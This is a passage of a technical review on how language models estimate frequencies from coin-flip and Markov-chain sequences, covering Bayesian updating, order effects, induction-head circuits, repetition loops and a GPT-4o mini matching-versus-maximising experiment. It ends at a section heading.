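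Across the nine models, a list of 64 flips affected the prediction as much as 20 to 53 new flips would, and a summary of the same flips affected it as much as 9 to 151 would. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the counts as part of its reasoning, both formats had the effect of 58 to 67 new flips. Two prompts can therefore produce the same prediction of 70% but lead to different predictions after a few more flips.

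All the figures for lists are below 64, as expected if older flips count for less. But they correspond to a γ of roughly 0.97 to 0.995 in the discounted formula, which is much weaker discounting than Gupta and colleagues found (0.31 to 0.91 in the table). The models and prompts differ, and Li and colleagues' range includes estimates that models wrote out as numbers. It would be unwise to treat any fitted γ as a fixed property of a model.

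### Larger models that overshoot

In the results so far, models' predictions adapted too little, or too much to the latest flips. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found a different error in larger models. They tested seven tuned models, three from Llama 3 and four from Qwen 2.5, with 3 to 70 billion weights. Each model saw 100 flips from coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads, one flip per turn of a conversation.

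After each flip, Samanta and colleagues asked the model to predict the next one by choosing between two lettered options. They asked every question with the options in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second option, and used the token probability of heads as the model's estimate. They compared this estimate with the one given by the formula for a uniform prior.

The predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. However, smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the coin was biased. If a coin has a 75% chance of heads, predicting heads with a higher probability than that is boosting, or close to maximising if the predicted probability gets near 100%.

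The conversation format accounted for part of the error. When the researchers put all the flips in a single prompt instead, small models could give visibly different predictions for the same flips. The difference was smaller in larger models, but their predictions still did not match the formula.

Overshooting is hard to reconcile with the view that models update correctly from a poor prior. A Beta prior always gives a prediction between its starting value and the observed frequency. To predict 95% heads for a 75% coin, the prior would have to start above 95%, and to predict 5% for a 25% coin, it would have to start below 5%, so no single Beta prior can do both. A more unusual prior could, such as one that allows only coins with a 5% or a 95% chance of heads. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a model with this prior would be almost certain that it had the 95% coin.

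A simpler explanation is that the two studies gave the models different tasks. Gupta and colleagues asked models to continue unfinished reports of a flip, whereas Samanta and colleagues asked for a prediction. According to Wagner and Abend, the best response to a request for a prediction puts all the probability on the more common outcome, so a probability near 1 would not be the model's estimate of the coin's bias.

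The two experiments cannot settle this because they used different models, wording and answer formats. Li and colleagues' results do show that the choice of measurement matters within a single model. They found that Gemma-3-27B's probabilities for the next outcome were nearly deterministic after long lists of flips, so they did not try to calculate the weight of evidence from them. A direct test would give one model the same 75 heads and 25 tails, then compare its responses to an unfinished record, a request for a guess and a request for a percentage.

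### Does the order of the flips matter?

An ideal predictor for independent flips needs only the number of heads and the number of flips, so shuffling the list should not change its prediction. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. Discounting older flips violates it, because the order then affects the prediction. After seven heads followed by three tails, a predictor with γ = 0.9 and no prior gives heads a probability of 58%. If the three tails come first, the probability is 80%.

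Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a related test based on the martingale property, which says that a model's prediction should stay the same on average when it extends the data with its own guesses. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 71/102. Suppose it draws flip 101 from this prediction. Its next prediction rises to 72/103 if the flip is heads and falls to 71/103 if it is tails. Weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, these average exactly 71/102, because the invented flip adds no information.

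Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a clinical trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, the company running it asks a language model to fill in the results of the remaining 50 patients, repeats this many times, and uses the average to decide whether to continue the trial. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the decision will depend on how many patients it generated and in what order, even though there is no new data.

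Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4. Each model saw 50 flips from a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and then generated more. When the models generated 25 flips, most results were within the range expected from a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100, deviations were much more common. In an experiment with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 also deviated clearly. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

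The discounted predictor is sensitive to order but still has the martingale property, because it generates heads exactly as often as it predicts, so its own outputs do not change its prediction on average. Discounting alone would therefore not produce the drift that Falck and colleagues observed. Overshooting could produce it, because if a model gives heads a probability of 90% after a sequence that is 75% heads, its own flips will be 90% heads, which will push its later predictions higher still. Long outputs can also slip from random-looking results into repetition, which would have a similar effect.

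Falck and colleagues acknowledge that no real model will pass perfectly and that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the task at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Partly for this reason, they gave more weight to short sequences and removed outliers. This accumulation also makes failures on long sequences weaker evidence about how a model handles a single prediction.

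In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction but argue that the errors add little to the log loss. After 256 examples, they found that Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than that of a Bayesian predictor that starts its counts at half a head and half a tail. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was 0.011 bits. For comparison, the unavoidable loss on a 70/30 coin is 0.881 bits.

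If the correct probability is 0.70, a prediction of 0.62 adds only 0.020 bits per symbol on average to the length of a compressed sequence. That hardly matters for compression, but an error of 8 percentage points is large when checking whether a model matches a frequency.

Chlon and colleagues also asked whether the models could simply be reporting the observed frequency. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the two are hard to tell apart, since the observed frequency is 0.700 and the formula with a uniform prior gives 0.696. They differ more in short sequences. After four heads in four flips, the observed frequency gives tails a probability of zero, while the uniform prior gives it 1/6. Chlon and colleagues found that with four examples, the models' predictions, averaged over different orders of the examples, were clearly closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the observed frequency. By 256 examples,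 the difference had almost vanished. Adding 1 to each count before calculating the frequency fitted about as well as their Bayesian reference, as expected, because that is the formula for a uniform prior.

They traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a model that represents where each token is in the text. Small models they trained without it gave the same predictions for every order, to within rounding error. Order had a measurable effect with each of four common kinds of positional encoding. Removing the positions of examples from Qwen2.5-7B cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21, but made the predictions slightly worse overall. Shuffling the examples several times and averaging the predictions is safer, because the log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual orders.

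Fine-tuning may also make models less sensitive to the order of examples. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects, shuffling the earlier trials 50 times barely changed the models' predictions. This is correct if the order carries no information, but a model that ignored the earlier trials altogether would produce the same result.

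The dispute is partly about which task matters. Chlon and colleagues score one prediction at a time, always after real data, so a model's errors do not feed into its later predictions. Falck and colleagues let the model continue from its own output. The first method is more relevant to a single guess after 100 flips. When a model writes out a long series of flips, small errors can build up, so a low loss on each real flip does not guarantee a realistic series.

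### Rarer examples have a larger effect

The ideal predictor's reaction to a flip depends on how surprising the flip is. If m is its current probability of heads and N is the total number of real and imaginary flips so far, a new result x (1 for heads, 0 for tails) changes the prediction by

(x − m) / (N + 1)

The rarer outcome changes the prediction more. After 70 heads in 100 flips, another head raises the predicted frequency of heads by 0.3 percentage points, while a tail lowers it by 0.7.

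*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2025) looked for a similar pattern in ordinary language. English speakers can say "Alice gave Bob a book" or "Alice gave a book to Bob", and they tend to repeat whichever structure they have just encountered. Psychologists have found that this tendency is stronger when the first sentence has an unusual structure for its verb, which they call the inverse frequency effect.

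The researchers measured how one sentence changed the probability of each structure in the next. They used 22 verbs and about 92,000 pairs of sentences, with no words in common within a pair, so the models could not just copy words. They first measured how strongly each model associated each verb with the structure that uses "to" or "for". If a verb usually takes "to" or "for", a sentence that uses it with the other structure should be surprising, and should lower the probability of "to" or "for" in the next sentence by more.

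All the models tended to repeat the structure of the first sentence, but only some showed the inverse frequency effect. GPT-2 did not show it reliably at any of three sizes. In the three Llama 2 models and a GPT-3 base model, the effect was clear when the first sentence had the structure without "to" or "for" and the recipient was a pronoun. The probability fell by 8 to 10 percentage points from verbs that never take "to" or "for" to verbs that always do. When the first sentence used "to" or "for", the effect was clear only in the largest Llama 2 model and GPT-3. With nouns instead of pronouns, every confidence interval included zero. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also reports an inverse frequency effect that depends on the verb.

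Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models show a stronger effect and that in-context learning, at least in this case, is driven by errors in prediction. They connect this with the theory that a model processes examples in a way that resembles training by gradient descent, although its weights stay fixed. But as in the comparison with coins, a Bayesian predictor also reacts more to surprising data, so the effect alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The evidence on size also comes mostly from the contrast between GPT-2 and the later models, since GPT-3 has over ten times as many weights as the largest Llama 2 model in the study but did not show a consistently larger effect.

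In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) later tried to reproduce the effect inside a Llama model. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed sentences with one of the two structures, then added this activity to its processing of a new sentence that had no examples before it. This made the model favour the recorded structure, but surprising examples no longer had a larger effect than expected ones. The difference disappeared even though the recorded activity contained information about how surprising each example was, and changing that information changed the model's preferences.

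## How attention heads turn earlier tokens into predictions

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates these lists. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. An attention head gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then uses these weights, which add up to 1, to average the information at those positions. After the last layer, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into token probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

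An attention head averages over earlier tokens, so its output can approximate their frequencies. If it weights 100 earlier tokens equally and 70 of them are B, the average is 70% B. But in most sequences the next token depends on the current one, so the overall frequency predicts it poorly. Averaging only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token works better. An attention head that does this is called an induction head, and it depends on another head in an earlier layer.

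### The two-layer circuit

Take the sequence A B A C A B A, and suppose the model has to predict what follows the final A.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Mark | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head gives all its attention to the position just before the current one and copies the token it finds there. Every position now carries a mark showing which token came before it.
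2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, A, with the marks. Positions 2, 4 and 6 match, so each gets a third of the attention.
3. The induction head averages the tokens at those positions, which are B, C and B. The result is 2/3 B and 1/3 C.

These are the frequencies with which B and C have followed A. Such frequencies are called n-gram statistics, or bigram statistics when they cover pairs of tokens. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gives weights for a two-layer transformer that carries out these steps. A single layer isn't enough, because without the marks an attention head can weight a position only by its token and its distance, and neither shows which token came before that position.

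The circuit's prediction for a list of coin flips depends on the punctuation. If the list has commas and ends with one, the current token is a comma, so an induction head would find the earlier commas and average the flips after them. That includes every flip but the first, so the result is close to the overall frequency. Without commas, the current token is the latest flip, and the head would average only the flips that came after earlier flips with the same outcome. For a list of 70 heads and 30 tails that ends in tails, it would average 29 flips instead of 99, so the prediction would be noisier.

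### From an average to a probability

An exact average does not guarantee exact matching, because a standard transformer adds the average to the logits and softmax then changes it. Suppose only two outcomes are possible, one with frequency f, and the model multiplies the averages by a scale s to get the logits. The probability of that outcome is then

1 / (1 + exp(−s(2f − 1)))

With a scale of 2.08, an average of 2/3 gives a probability of 2/3, but an average of 0.9 gives only about 0.84, leaving 0.16 for the other outcome. Other scales give different errors.

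| Observed frequency | Scale 1 | Scale 2.08 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 67% | 58% | 67% | 79% |
| 90% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 100% | 73% | 89% | 98% |

These figures illustrate an induction head working alone and are not measurements of a real model. They show that the same circuit can produce matching, boosting or predictions too close to 50%, depending on one number. For exact matching at every frequency, the difference between the two logits would have to be log(f/(1 − f)), which rises steeply as f approaches 1. A straight line can only approximate this curve, although later layers can correct the error. Later layers also have to lower the logits of the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary, since a logit of zero still gives a token some probability.

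Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote and report that a straight-line approximation can come close to the best possible loss. This is plausible because predicting 0.84 instead of 0.9 adds only about 0.02 bits to the expected loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct the error.

### Learning the circuit from Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences from such chains, mostly with two or three symbols and 100 tokens per sequence. Each sequence came from a new chain with randomly chosen probabilities, so the models had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself.

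For this task, the best prediction is almost exactly

P(j follows i) = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i, Nᵢ is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. This is Laplace's rule of succession, extended to k outcomes and applied separately to each current token. After A B A C A B A, the rule gives B a probability of 3/6, C 2/6 and A 1/6.

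The models improved in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. They soon learned to predict symbols according to their overall frequency in the sequence, and then barely improved for a long time. Then the loss dropped suddenly as the models began to use pairs of symbols. They ended up close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, and by then their attention weights matched the two-layer circuit. Models with only one layer never did noticeably better than predicting from overall frequencies, even with eight times as much training.

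A model on the plateau matches how often each symbol appears overall, instead of how often it appears after the previous symbol. Suppose A makes up 70% of a sequence, and follows another A 90% of the time but follows B only 23% of the time. A model on the plateau always gives A a probability of about 70%, while a model that has learned the pairs gives it 90% after an A and 23% after a B. Over the whole sequence, both models give A an average probability of 70%, so a researcher who looked only at the average could not tell them apart.

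Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one. When they trained models on chains where overall frequencies carried no information, the models learned to use pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In their mathematical analysis of a simplified model, the matching step in the second layer begins to form before the previous-token step receives a useful training signal. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a more general reason for the plateaus. Predictors that use shorter runs of tokens than the task requires are near-stationary points of training, where the gradient is close to zero and the weights change slowly.

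The stages also appeared when the next symbol depended on the previous two. Models with three attention heads per layer moved from uniform predictions to predictions based on single symbols, then pairs, then triples. Models with one attention head per layer never got beyond pairs.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises Edelman and colleagues' study for assuming unlimited training data and not exploring how well models cope with a different prior. The second criticism is a little too strong, because the study tested some models on kinds of chain that were not in their training data. But unlimited data is a real advantage, because memorising chains doesn't help a model that never sees the same one twice.

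### A proof that training finds the circuit

Edelman and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers two training steps in a simplified model. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved that training a fuller transformer, with a feed-forward network between its two attention layers, converges to a more general version of the circuit. In their task, a symbol can depend on several earlier symbols, which need not be adjacent.

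In the trained model, the first attention layer copies recent tokens to each position, and the feed-forward network selects the ones that help predict the next token. The second attention layer compares the selected tokens at each earlier position with those at the current position. If any positions match exactly, the model predicts the average of the tokens found there. If none match, it predicts the average of nearly all the earlier tokens.

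Comparing a longer history of tokens gives more specific matches, but fewer of them to average, because longer histories recur less often. In Chen and colleagues' proof, the measure used to select the tokens is higher for histories that give more information about the next token and lower for rare ones. With a short sequence, the trained model may therefore ignore a token that affects the outcome, because including it would leave too few matches.

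The proof assumes favourable conditions in which the feed-forward network, the first attention layer and the second attention layer are trained one after another, and each attention head in the first layer starts out giving more weight to a different earlier position. It also treats training as continuous instead of a series of steps. Chen and colleagues report similar results from experiments that trained the whole model at once, so training in stages seems to be a convenience for the proof.

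### Matching longer runs of text

Language models can pick up much more from a prompt than repeated pairs. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on artificial languages, each generated by a random machine with 4 to 12 hidden states. A model saw 10 to 20 strings from a new language and had to predict each next symbol. An ideal predictor would infer which machine had produced the strings.

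The transformers seemed to rely on n-gram statistics instead. In an eight-layer transformer, attention heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, and together they gave every position a record of the two tokens before it. A head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the prompt's last two tokens. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head. It did not single out tokens produced from the same hidden state, which we would expect it to do if the model had inferred the machine.

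The predictions supported this reading. Akyürek and colleagues trained a small network to combine the frequencies of single tokens with those of the tokens that had followed the last one or two, and gave it no other input. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were much closer to those of this reweighted n-gram model than to the true probabilities, with total variation distances of 0.16 and 0.36 respectively. Two transformers trained from different random starting weights differed by 0.11.

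The researchers also built n-gram heads directly into language models with 340 million weights and trained them on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. This lowered the perplexity of a Llama-style transformer from 16.96 to 15.82, or 6.7%. (Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss, so lower is better.) Models of two other designs improved by 4.2% and 2.6%. In one of these, n-gram heads that matched only a single token improved perplexity by 0.7%, so most of the benefit came from longer matches. Matching runs of tokens therefore helps with real language, and the result implies that a transformer of this size, trained on this much text, does not learn to do it as well as it could.

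### Interpolating between n-gram orders

Long runs of tokens rarely recur, so exact matching often has only a few matches to average, and it gives a probability of zero to any token that has not yet followed one of them. Older n-gram models had the same problem, and their designers dealt with it by mixing in the statistics of shorter runs or by adding a small number to every count. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, July 2026) showed that the induction circuit can do both.

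Their starting point is that real attention weights are finite. Unless attention to matching positions is extremely strong, some of it goes to positions that match only partly or not at all. If the next token depends on the previous k tokens, the circuit's prediction for a token m is

P(m) = [e^κ/V + Σ e^(β|M|) N_M(m)] / [e^κ + Σ e^(β|M|) N_M]

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. M is a set of places where an earlier context matches the current one, |M| is its size, and the sums run over all such sets, including the empty one. N_M is the number of earlier positions whose context matches the current one in exactly the places in M, and N_M(m) is the number of those positions that hold the token m. β sets how strongly the attention head weights matches, and in the full version each place has its own β. The e^κ terms apply only if the sequence begins with a special start token, and κ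 sets how much attention that token gets.

In A B A C A B A with k = 1, three positions follow an A (holding B, C and B) and three do not (all holding A). The formula gives these predictions:

| Setting | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| β = 2.2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| β very large | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| β very large, start token weighted as three matches | 50% | 33% | 17% |

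When β is zero, the marks have no effect and the circuit's prediction matches the frequencies of single tokens. As β grows, the prediction approaches the exact pair statistics. In between, it is a mixture of the two, with weights of 80% for the pair statistics and 20% for the single-token frequencies at β = 2.2. The weights also depend on how many positions match. If only one of the six had matched, the pair statistics would have had a weight of about 57%. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method, mixes n-grams in a similar way, but with fixed weights.

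The last row of the table is the Bayes-optimal prediction from the Markov chain experiments. The start token gets the same attention whatever the sequence contains, and it adds an equal amount to every symbol, much like the imaginary flips in a Beta prior. This makes the prediction depend on the amount of evidence, which averaging alone discards. B has the same average whether it followed A in 2 of 3 cases or in 200 of 300, but with the start token the predictions are 50% and 66%, so the smaller sample has less influence.

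D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on transformers trained on sequences of five symbols, where each symbol depended on the previous two. When the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, models with a start token used it to add to the counts, and models without one spread their attention over partial matches. Both came close to the best possible predictions. In a second task, contexts that shared their most recent symbol had similar probabilities, which made partial matches informative. The models then used partial matches even with a start token, gave more weight to matches on the most recent symbol, and outperformed every method that adds a fixed amount to the counts. A standard transformer learned the same mechanism as the simplified transformer used in the proof.

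The formula treats near and distant matches alike, so it does not explain why the models in Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments gave recent flips more weight. Attention that weakens with distance could explain this. If an attention score falls by 0.105 with each flip further back, the corresponding weight is multiplied by 0.9 each time, which is the exponential discounting described in the previous section.

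### How copying feeds on itself

Every token that a model generates becomes part of the text it predicts from, so each time the model repeats a pattern, it adds evidence for repeating it again. For example, after A B A C A B A, a model that always takes the most probable token writes B. If A comes next, B has now followed A in three cases out of four, and after another round in four out of five.

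When a model draws tokens at random, their frequencies drift on average if it boosts the more common token, but not if it matches the frequencies already in the text. With a scale of 4 in the earlier table, a token with a frequency of 60% gets a probability of 69%. As the model's own output fills the text, that frequency tends to climb until it levels off at about 98%. The same feedback could affect a model in a repeated game, where its earlier choices fill the prompt.

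Mechanistic studies suggest that copying only partly explains repetition. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and always took the most probable token. 82% of the continuations became repetitive. Mahaut and Franzon then compared these natural loops with prompted ones, in which the prompt contained the repeated phrase twice.

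The probability of continuing the loop rose with each cycle in both conditions, but it started high in natural loops and much lower in prompted ones. Two attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop. In natural loops, their contribution peaked only after the model had produced two cycles. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts a natural loop, and that the copying mechanism starts contributing once the text contains enough repetition. Many attention heads contributed a little to natural loops. In prompted loops, most had almost no effect and a few increasingly counteracted the repetition. The researchers estimated each head's contribution from the tokens its output favoured and didn't switch any heads off, so the results show which heads were involved but not which were necessary.

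*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes two kinds of repetition. One is driven by examples in the prompt and relies on a circuit that develops late in training. The other is a fallback that appears early in training, in which attention concentrates on uninformative tokens such as line breaks. The survey also describes a theory of "induction head toxicity", according to which loops occur when induction heads dominate the logits and leave other attention heads with little influence. In this account, certain neurons in later parts of the model amplify the copying signal.

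The link between those neurons and induction heads may vary between models. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that the two were most common in some of the same layers of Gemma-2B, but not strongly aligned in the Pythia and Llama models it tested. Being in similar layers would be weak evidence of a connection, since a neuron could amplify a signal from several layers earlier.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that looping became less severe as models grew and their tuning data improved, but that severe looping has returned in models trained to reason at length. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that such models concentrate their attention on the first tokens of the text and the most recent ones. Once repeated text fills the recent part, it receives even more attention, which makes another repetition more likely. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes these loops as self-reinforcing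 states with low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability goes to a few tokens. Choosing tokens at random then does little to break the loop. For example, if every token in a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.99, the model repeats the whole phrase unchanged about 90% of the time.

Researchers still disagree about whether models repeat themselves because of the training text or because of the network. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), independent researcher Vera Zúñiga cites an experiment in which the amount of repetition in the training text affected how much models repeated themselves. Zúñiga also compared Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M, two transformers of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Zúñiga started each model with two random tokens, took its most probable next token, and kept predicting from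 only the latest two tokens. Of 96 such starts, 43% led Pythia-160M to a token that then repeated forever, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M.

Something besides the training text and model size must therefore affect this tendency, so it is partly model-specific. But the comparison cannot identify the cause, because the two models also differ in their tokenizers and training settings. The result may not apply to ordinary prompts either. Vera Zúñiga reports that nine tokens of preceding text changed the results substantially, and that the measure fell to zero in four of six models when they could use the latest 16 tokens.

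### From small models to large ones

The most exact results in this section come from two-layer models with a few symbols. Edelman and colleagues' transformers used vectors of 16 numbers and trained only on Markov chains, so estimating frequencies from the sequence was the one way to reduce the loss. A large language model trains on text in which grammar, meaning and facts also help predict the next token. Its induction heads contribute to the logits alongside many other components, including any that favour a particular word.

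There is good evidence that the basic circuit exists in larger models. Edelman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, which found that in-context learning improved suddenly during the training of both small and large transformers and linked this to induction heads. The 2026 survey on resource threats cites experiments in which researchers disabled individual attention heads and found that induction heads were essential for learning from a few examples. The success of n-gram heads on ordinary text is further support, though those models were small by current standards. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* cites a finding that large models, too, learn simple n-gram patterns before more complex ones.

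Pretrained models may also do more than count n-grams. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) concerns sequences in which unobserved states determine the outcomes, so counting runs of tokens is not generally the best method. A capable model could combine several methods and choose between them based on the prompt, which none of the formulas above describes.

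The mathematics therefore applies less well to large models than the circuit does. It explains how a transformer could match frequencies, and why small changes in attention or scale would lead to boosting or overly cautious predictions, but it does not predict which of these a given large model will do.

Disabling induction heads in a large model while it reads a list of coin flips could test whether they do the counting. If they do the counting, the prediction should move back towards the model's initial preference. A list with 30% heads would show this shift more clearly than one with 70%, because the models in Gupta and colleagues' experiments favoured heads from the start.

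## Counts, individual outcomes and the limits of association

Researchers can switch off attention heads only in models whose weights they have. With most commercial models, they have to infer the process from the answers. Zaroukian did this with GPT-4o mini in a draft paper, using prompts she ran in November 2024.

### The experiment with GPT-4o mini

Half the prompts described a coin "whose fairness is unknown" that the user had flipped 100 times. The other half described a bag with an unknown number of black and white balls, from which the user had drawn a ball 100 times, putting it back each time. One outcome had occurred 70 times and the other 30. Some prompts gave only these totals, while others listed all 100 outcomes in order. The model had to predict either the next outcome or the next ten.

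Zaroukian also swapped which outcome was more common. Combining two scenarios, two formats, two majority outcomes and two answer lengths gave 16 prompts. She ran each prompt 20 times, always in a new chat, for 320 responses.

When GPT-4o mini predicted a single outcome, it almost always chose the more common one. In the 80 responses per scenario where it predicted ten outcomes, it chose the more common one in 81.13% of coin predictions (649 of 800) and 84.13% of ball predictions (673 of 800). If the frequencies stayed the same, these predictions would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 58% for matching and 70% for maximising.

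Zaroukian analysed the runs of ten with a generalised linear model, a form of regression. Neither the scenario nor the format had a significant effect by itself, but the two interacted, meaning the effect of listing the outcomes differed between coins and balls. She was somewhat surprised that the scenarios did not differ overall. Most coins in the training text were probably fair, which could have pulled the coin predictions towards 50/50.

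She concludes that GPT-4o mini was neither clearly matching nor clearly maximising. She thinks the most likely explanation is a combination of the model's idiosyncratic weights and the limits of what a system that reasons by association can do with patterns, lists and totals. She does describe the single predictions as both rational and humanlike, and compares the runs of ten to the boosting another tester saw when asking a model for an 80/20 split.

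### What the single predictions rule out

A model that matched the frequencies would have named the more common outcome in about 112 of the 160 single predictions, give or take 6. The model's answers were nearly unanimous, which is far outside that range, so it was close to maximising in its single predictions.

These answers also rule out copying the latest outcome. Both coin lists in the paper's appendix end in tails and both ball lists end in black, so a model that repeated the last outcome would have named the more common outcome for only one list in each pair. Several of the small models tested by Gupta and colleagues would repeat the last outcome if they always took the most probable token.

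Zaroukian did not record the token probabilities, and the single predictions do not reveal them. Her paper also does not state the temperature, and a low setting could have turned a modest lead for heads into near-unanimous answers. OpenAI's programming interface can provide token probabilities, at least for a closely related model. AI Singapore's *Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* (2025) includes code that asks GPT-4o to flip a coin, limits the reply to one token and retrieves the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

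The same method would work well for prompts that give totals. It is harder to apply to lists, because GPT-4o mini usually summarised the list before predicting, and the probability of heads would then depend on that summary.

### What an average over ten predictions can hide

A maximiser would name the more common outcome ten times in every reply, and a model that composed a proportional list would name it seven times. Independent draws at 70% would also average seven, but the count would vary between replies with a standard deviation of 1.45.

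None of these fits an average above 80%. If the coin predictions were independent draws with a 70% chance of the more common outcome, for example, about 560 of them, give or take 13, should have named that outcome, but 649 did. A mixture of two strategies could fit. If 40% of replies named the more common outcome all ten times and the other 60% named it seven times, the average would be 82%.

The table compares this mixture with other processes, two of which have the same average.

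| Process behind the replies | Average out of 10 | Standard deviation | Replies with all 10 | Replies with 8 or 9 | Replies with 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always a 7/3 list | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent draws at 70% | 7 | 1.45 | 3% | 35% | 27% |
| Independent draws at 82% | 8.2 | 1.21 | 14% | 60% | 17% |
| 40% all-majority replies, 60% 7/3 lists | 8.2 | 1.47 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
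| 80% 8/2 lists, 20% 9/1 lists | 8.2 | 0.40 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last three processes would lead to different conclusions. Independent draws at 82% would be genuine boosting. In the mixture, the model would maximise in some replies and match in others, so "neither" would misdescribe every reply. In the last row, the model would be composing a series to a quota that was set too high.

The standard deviation does not separate the processes well, because the mixture and independent draws at 70% have nearly the same standard deviation. The number of replies with eight or nine majority outcomes is more useful. Out of 80 replies, independent draws at 82% should produce about 48 of these, and the mixture should produce none. Zaroukian reports averages but not the spread across replies, so her published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, although the original replies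 probably would be.

The averages also combine prompts with opposite majorities, which can hide a bias towards one word. If the model predicted heads 92% of the time when heads was more common, but tails only 70% of the time when tails was, the average would still be 81%. GPT-4o mini may well have such a bias. According to *GPT-4o-mini Behavioral Fingerprint*, a commercial web page based on tests from July 2026, the model produced heads in 85% of coin flips at a temperature of 1. That is weak evidence, but Zaroukian's design includes the swapped prompts needed to check for the bias.

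A bias towards heads would still not show that the model's weights are idiosyncratic. The experiment tested one model, and many models favour heads.

### Miscounted lists

The summaries that GPT-4o mini wrote before its predictions were usually wrong. In one example, the model counted 62 black balls and 48 white ones, which adds up to 110 in a list of 100. In others it described the outcomes as "roughly equal". Zaroukian connects this with earlier work by Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), who asked models to count how often a word occurred in a list. Accuracy fell sharply for longer lists and less common words.

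A miscount changes which choice rate would qualify as matching. The score that Koehler and James used for people, (C − E)/(1 − E), compares a person's choices (C) with that person's own estimate of the frequency (E). For the ball predictions, C is 0.8413. If E is the true frequency, 0.70, the score is 0.47, about halfway between matching and maximising. If E is 62/110, or 0.56, the score rises to 0.64. Zaroukian notes that the miscounts could make the model's choices closer to optimal than they first appear. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines one example of a miscount with an average over 80 replies.

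The written counts may not have affected the predictions at all. A model that relied on its own description of the outcomes as roughly equal would have little reason to favour the more common one. If replies with that description still favoured the correct outcome, the model must have used frequency information missing from its summary. Zaroukian plans to study the relation between counts and predictions in future work.

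Miscounting cannot fully explain the runs of ten either. Half the prompts gave totals instead of individual outcomes, so they required no counting, yet the format made no significant difference overall. A limit on counting is therefore a good explanation for the wrong summaries but not for the failure to maximise.

Zaroukian also suggests that the model may have learned in a roughly Bayesian way, assuming fairness less strongly for balls than for coins. This could explain why the ball predictions were slightly more lopsided, but not why both averages were above 80%. An assumption of fairness pulls the estimate below 70%, so a model that predicted outcomes in proportion to its estimate would name the more common one less than 70% of the time. The difference between the scenarios was only 24 predictions out of 800, which could easily be chance.

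The simplest explanation is that the two requests are different tasks. The model gives its best guess when asked for one outcome, but when asked for ten, it may write a plausible record of ten flips, in which the rarer outcome appears a few times.

### Why a list is harder than a total

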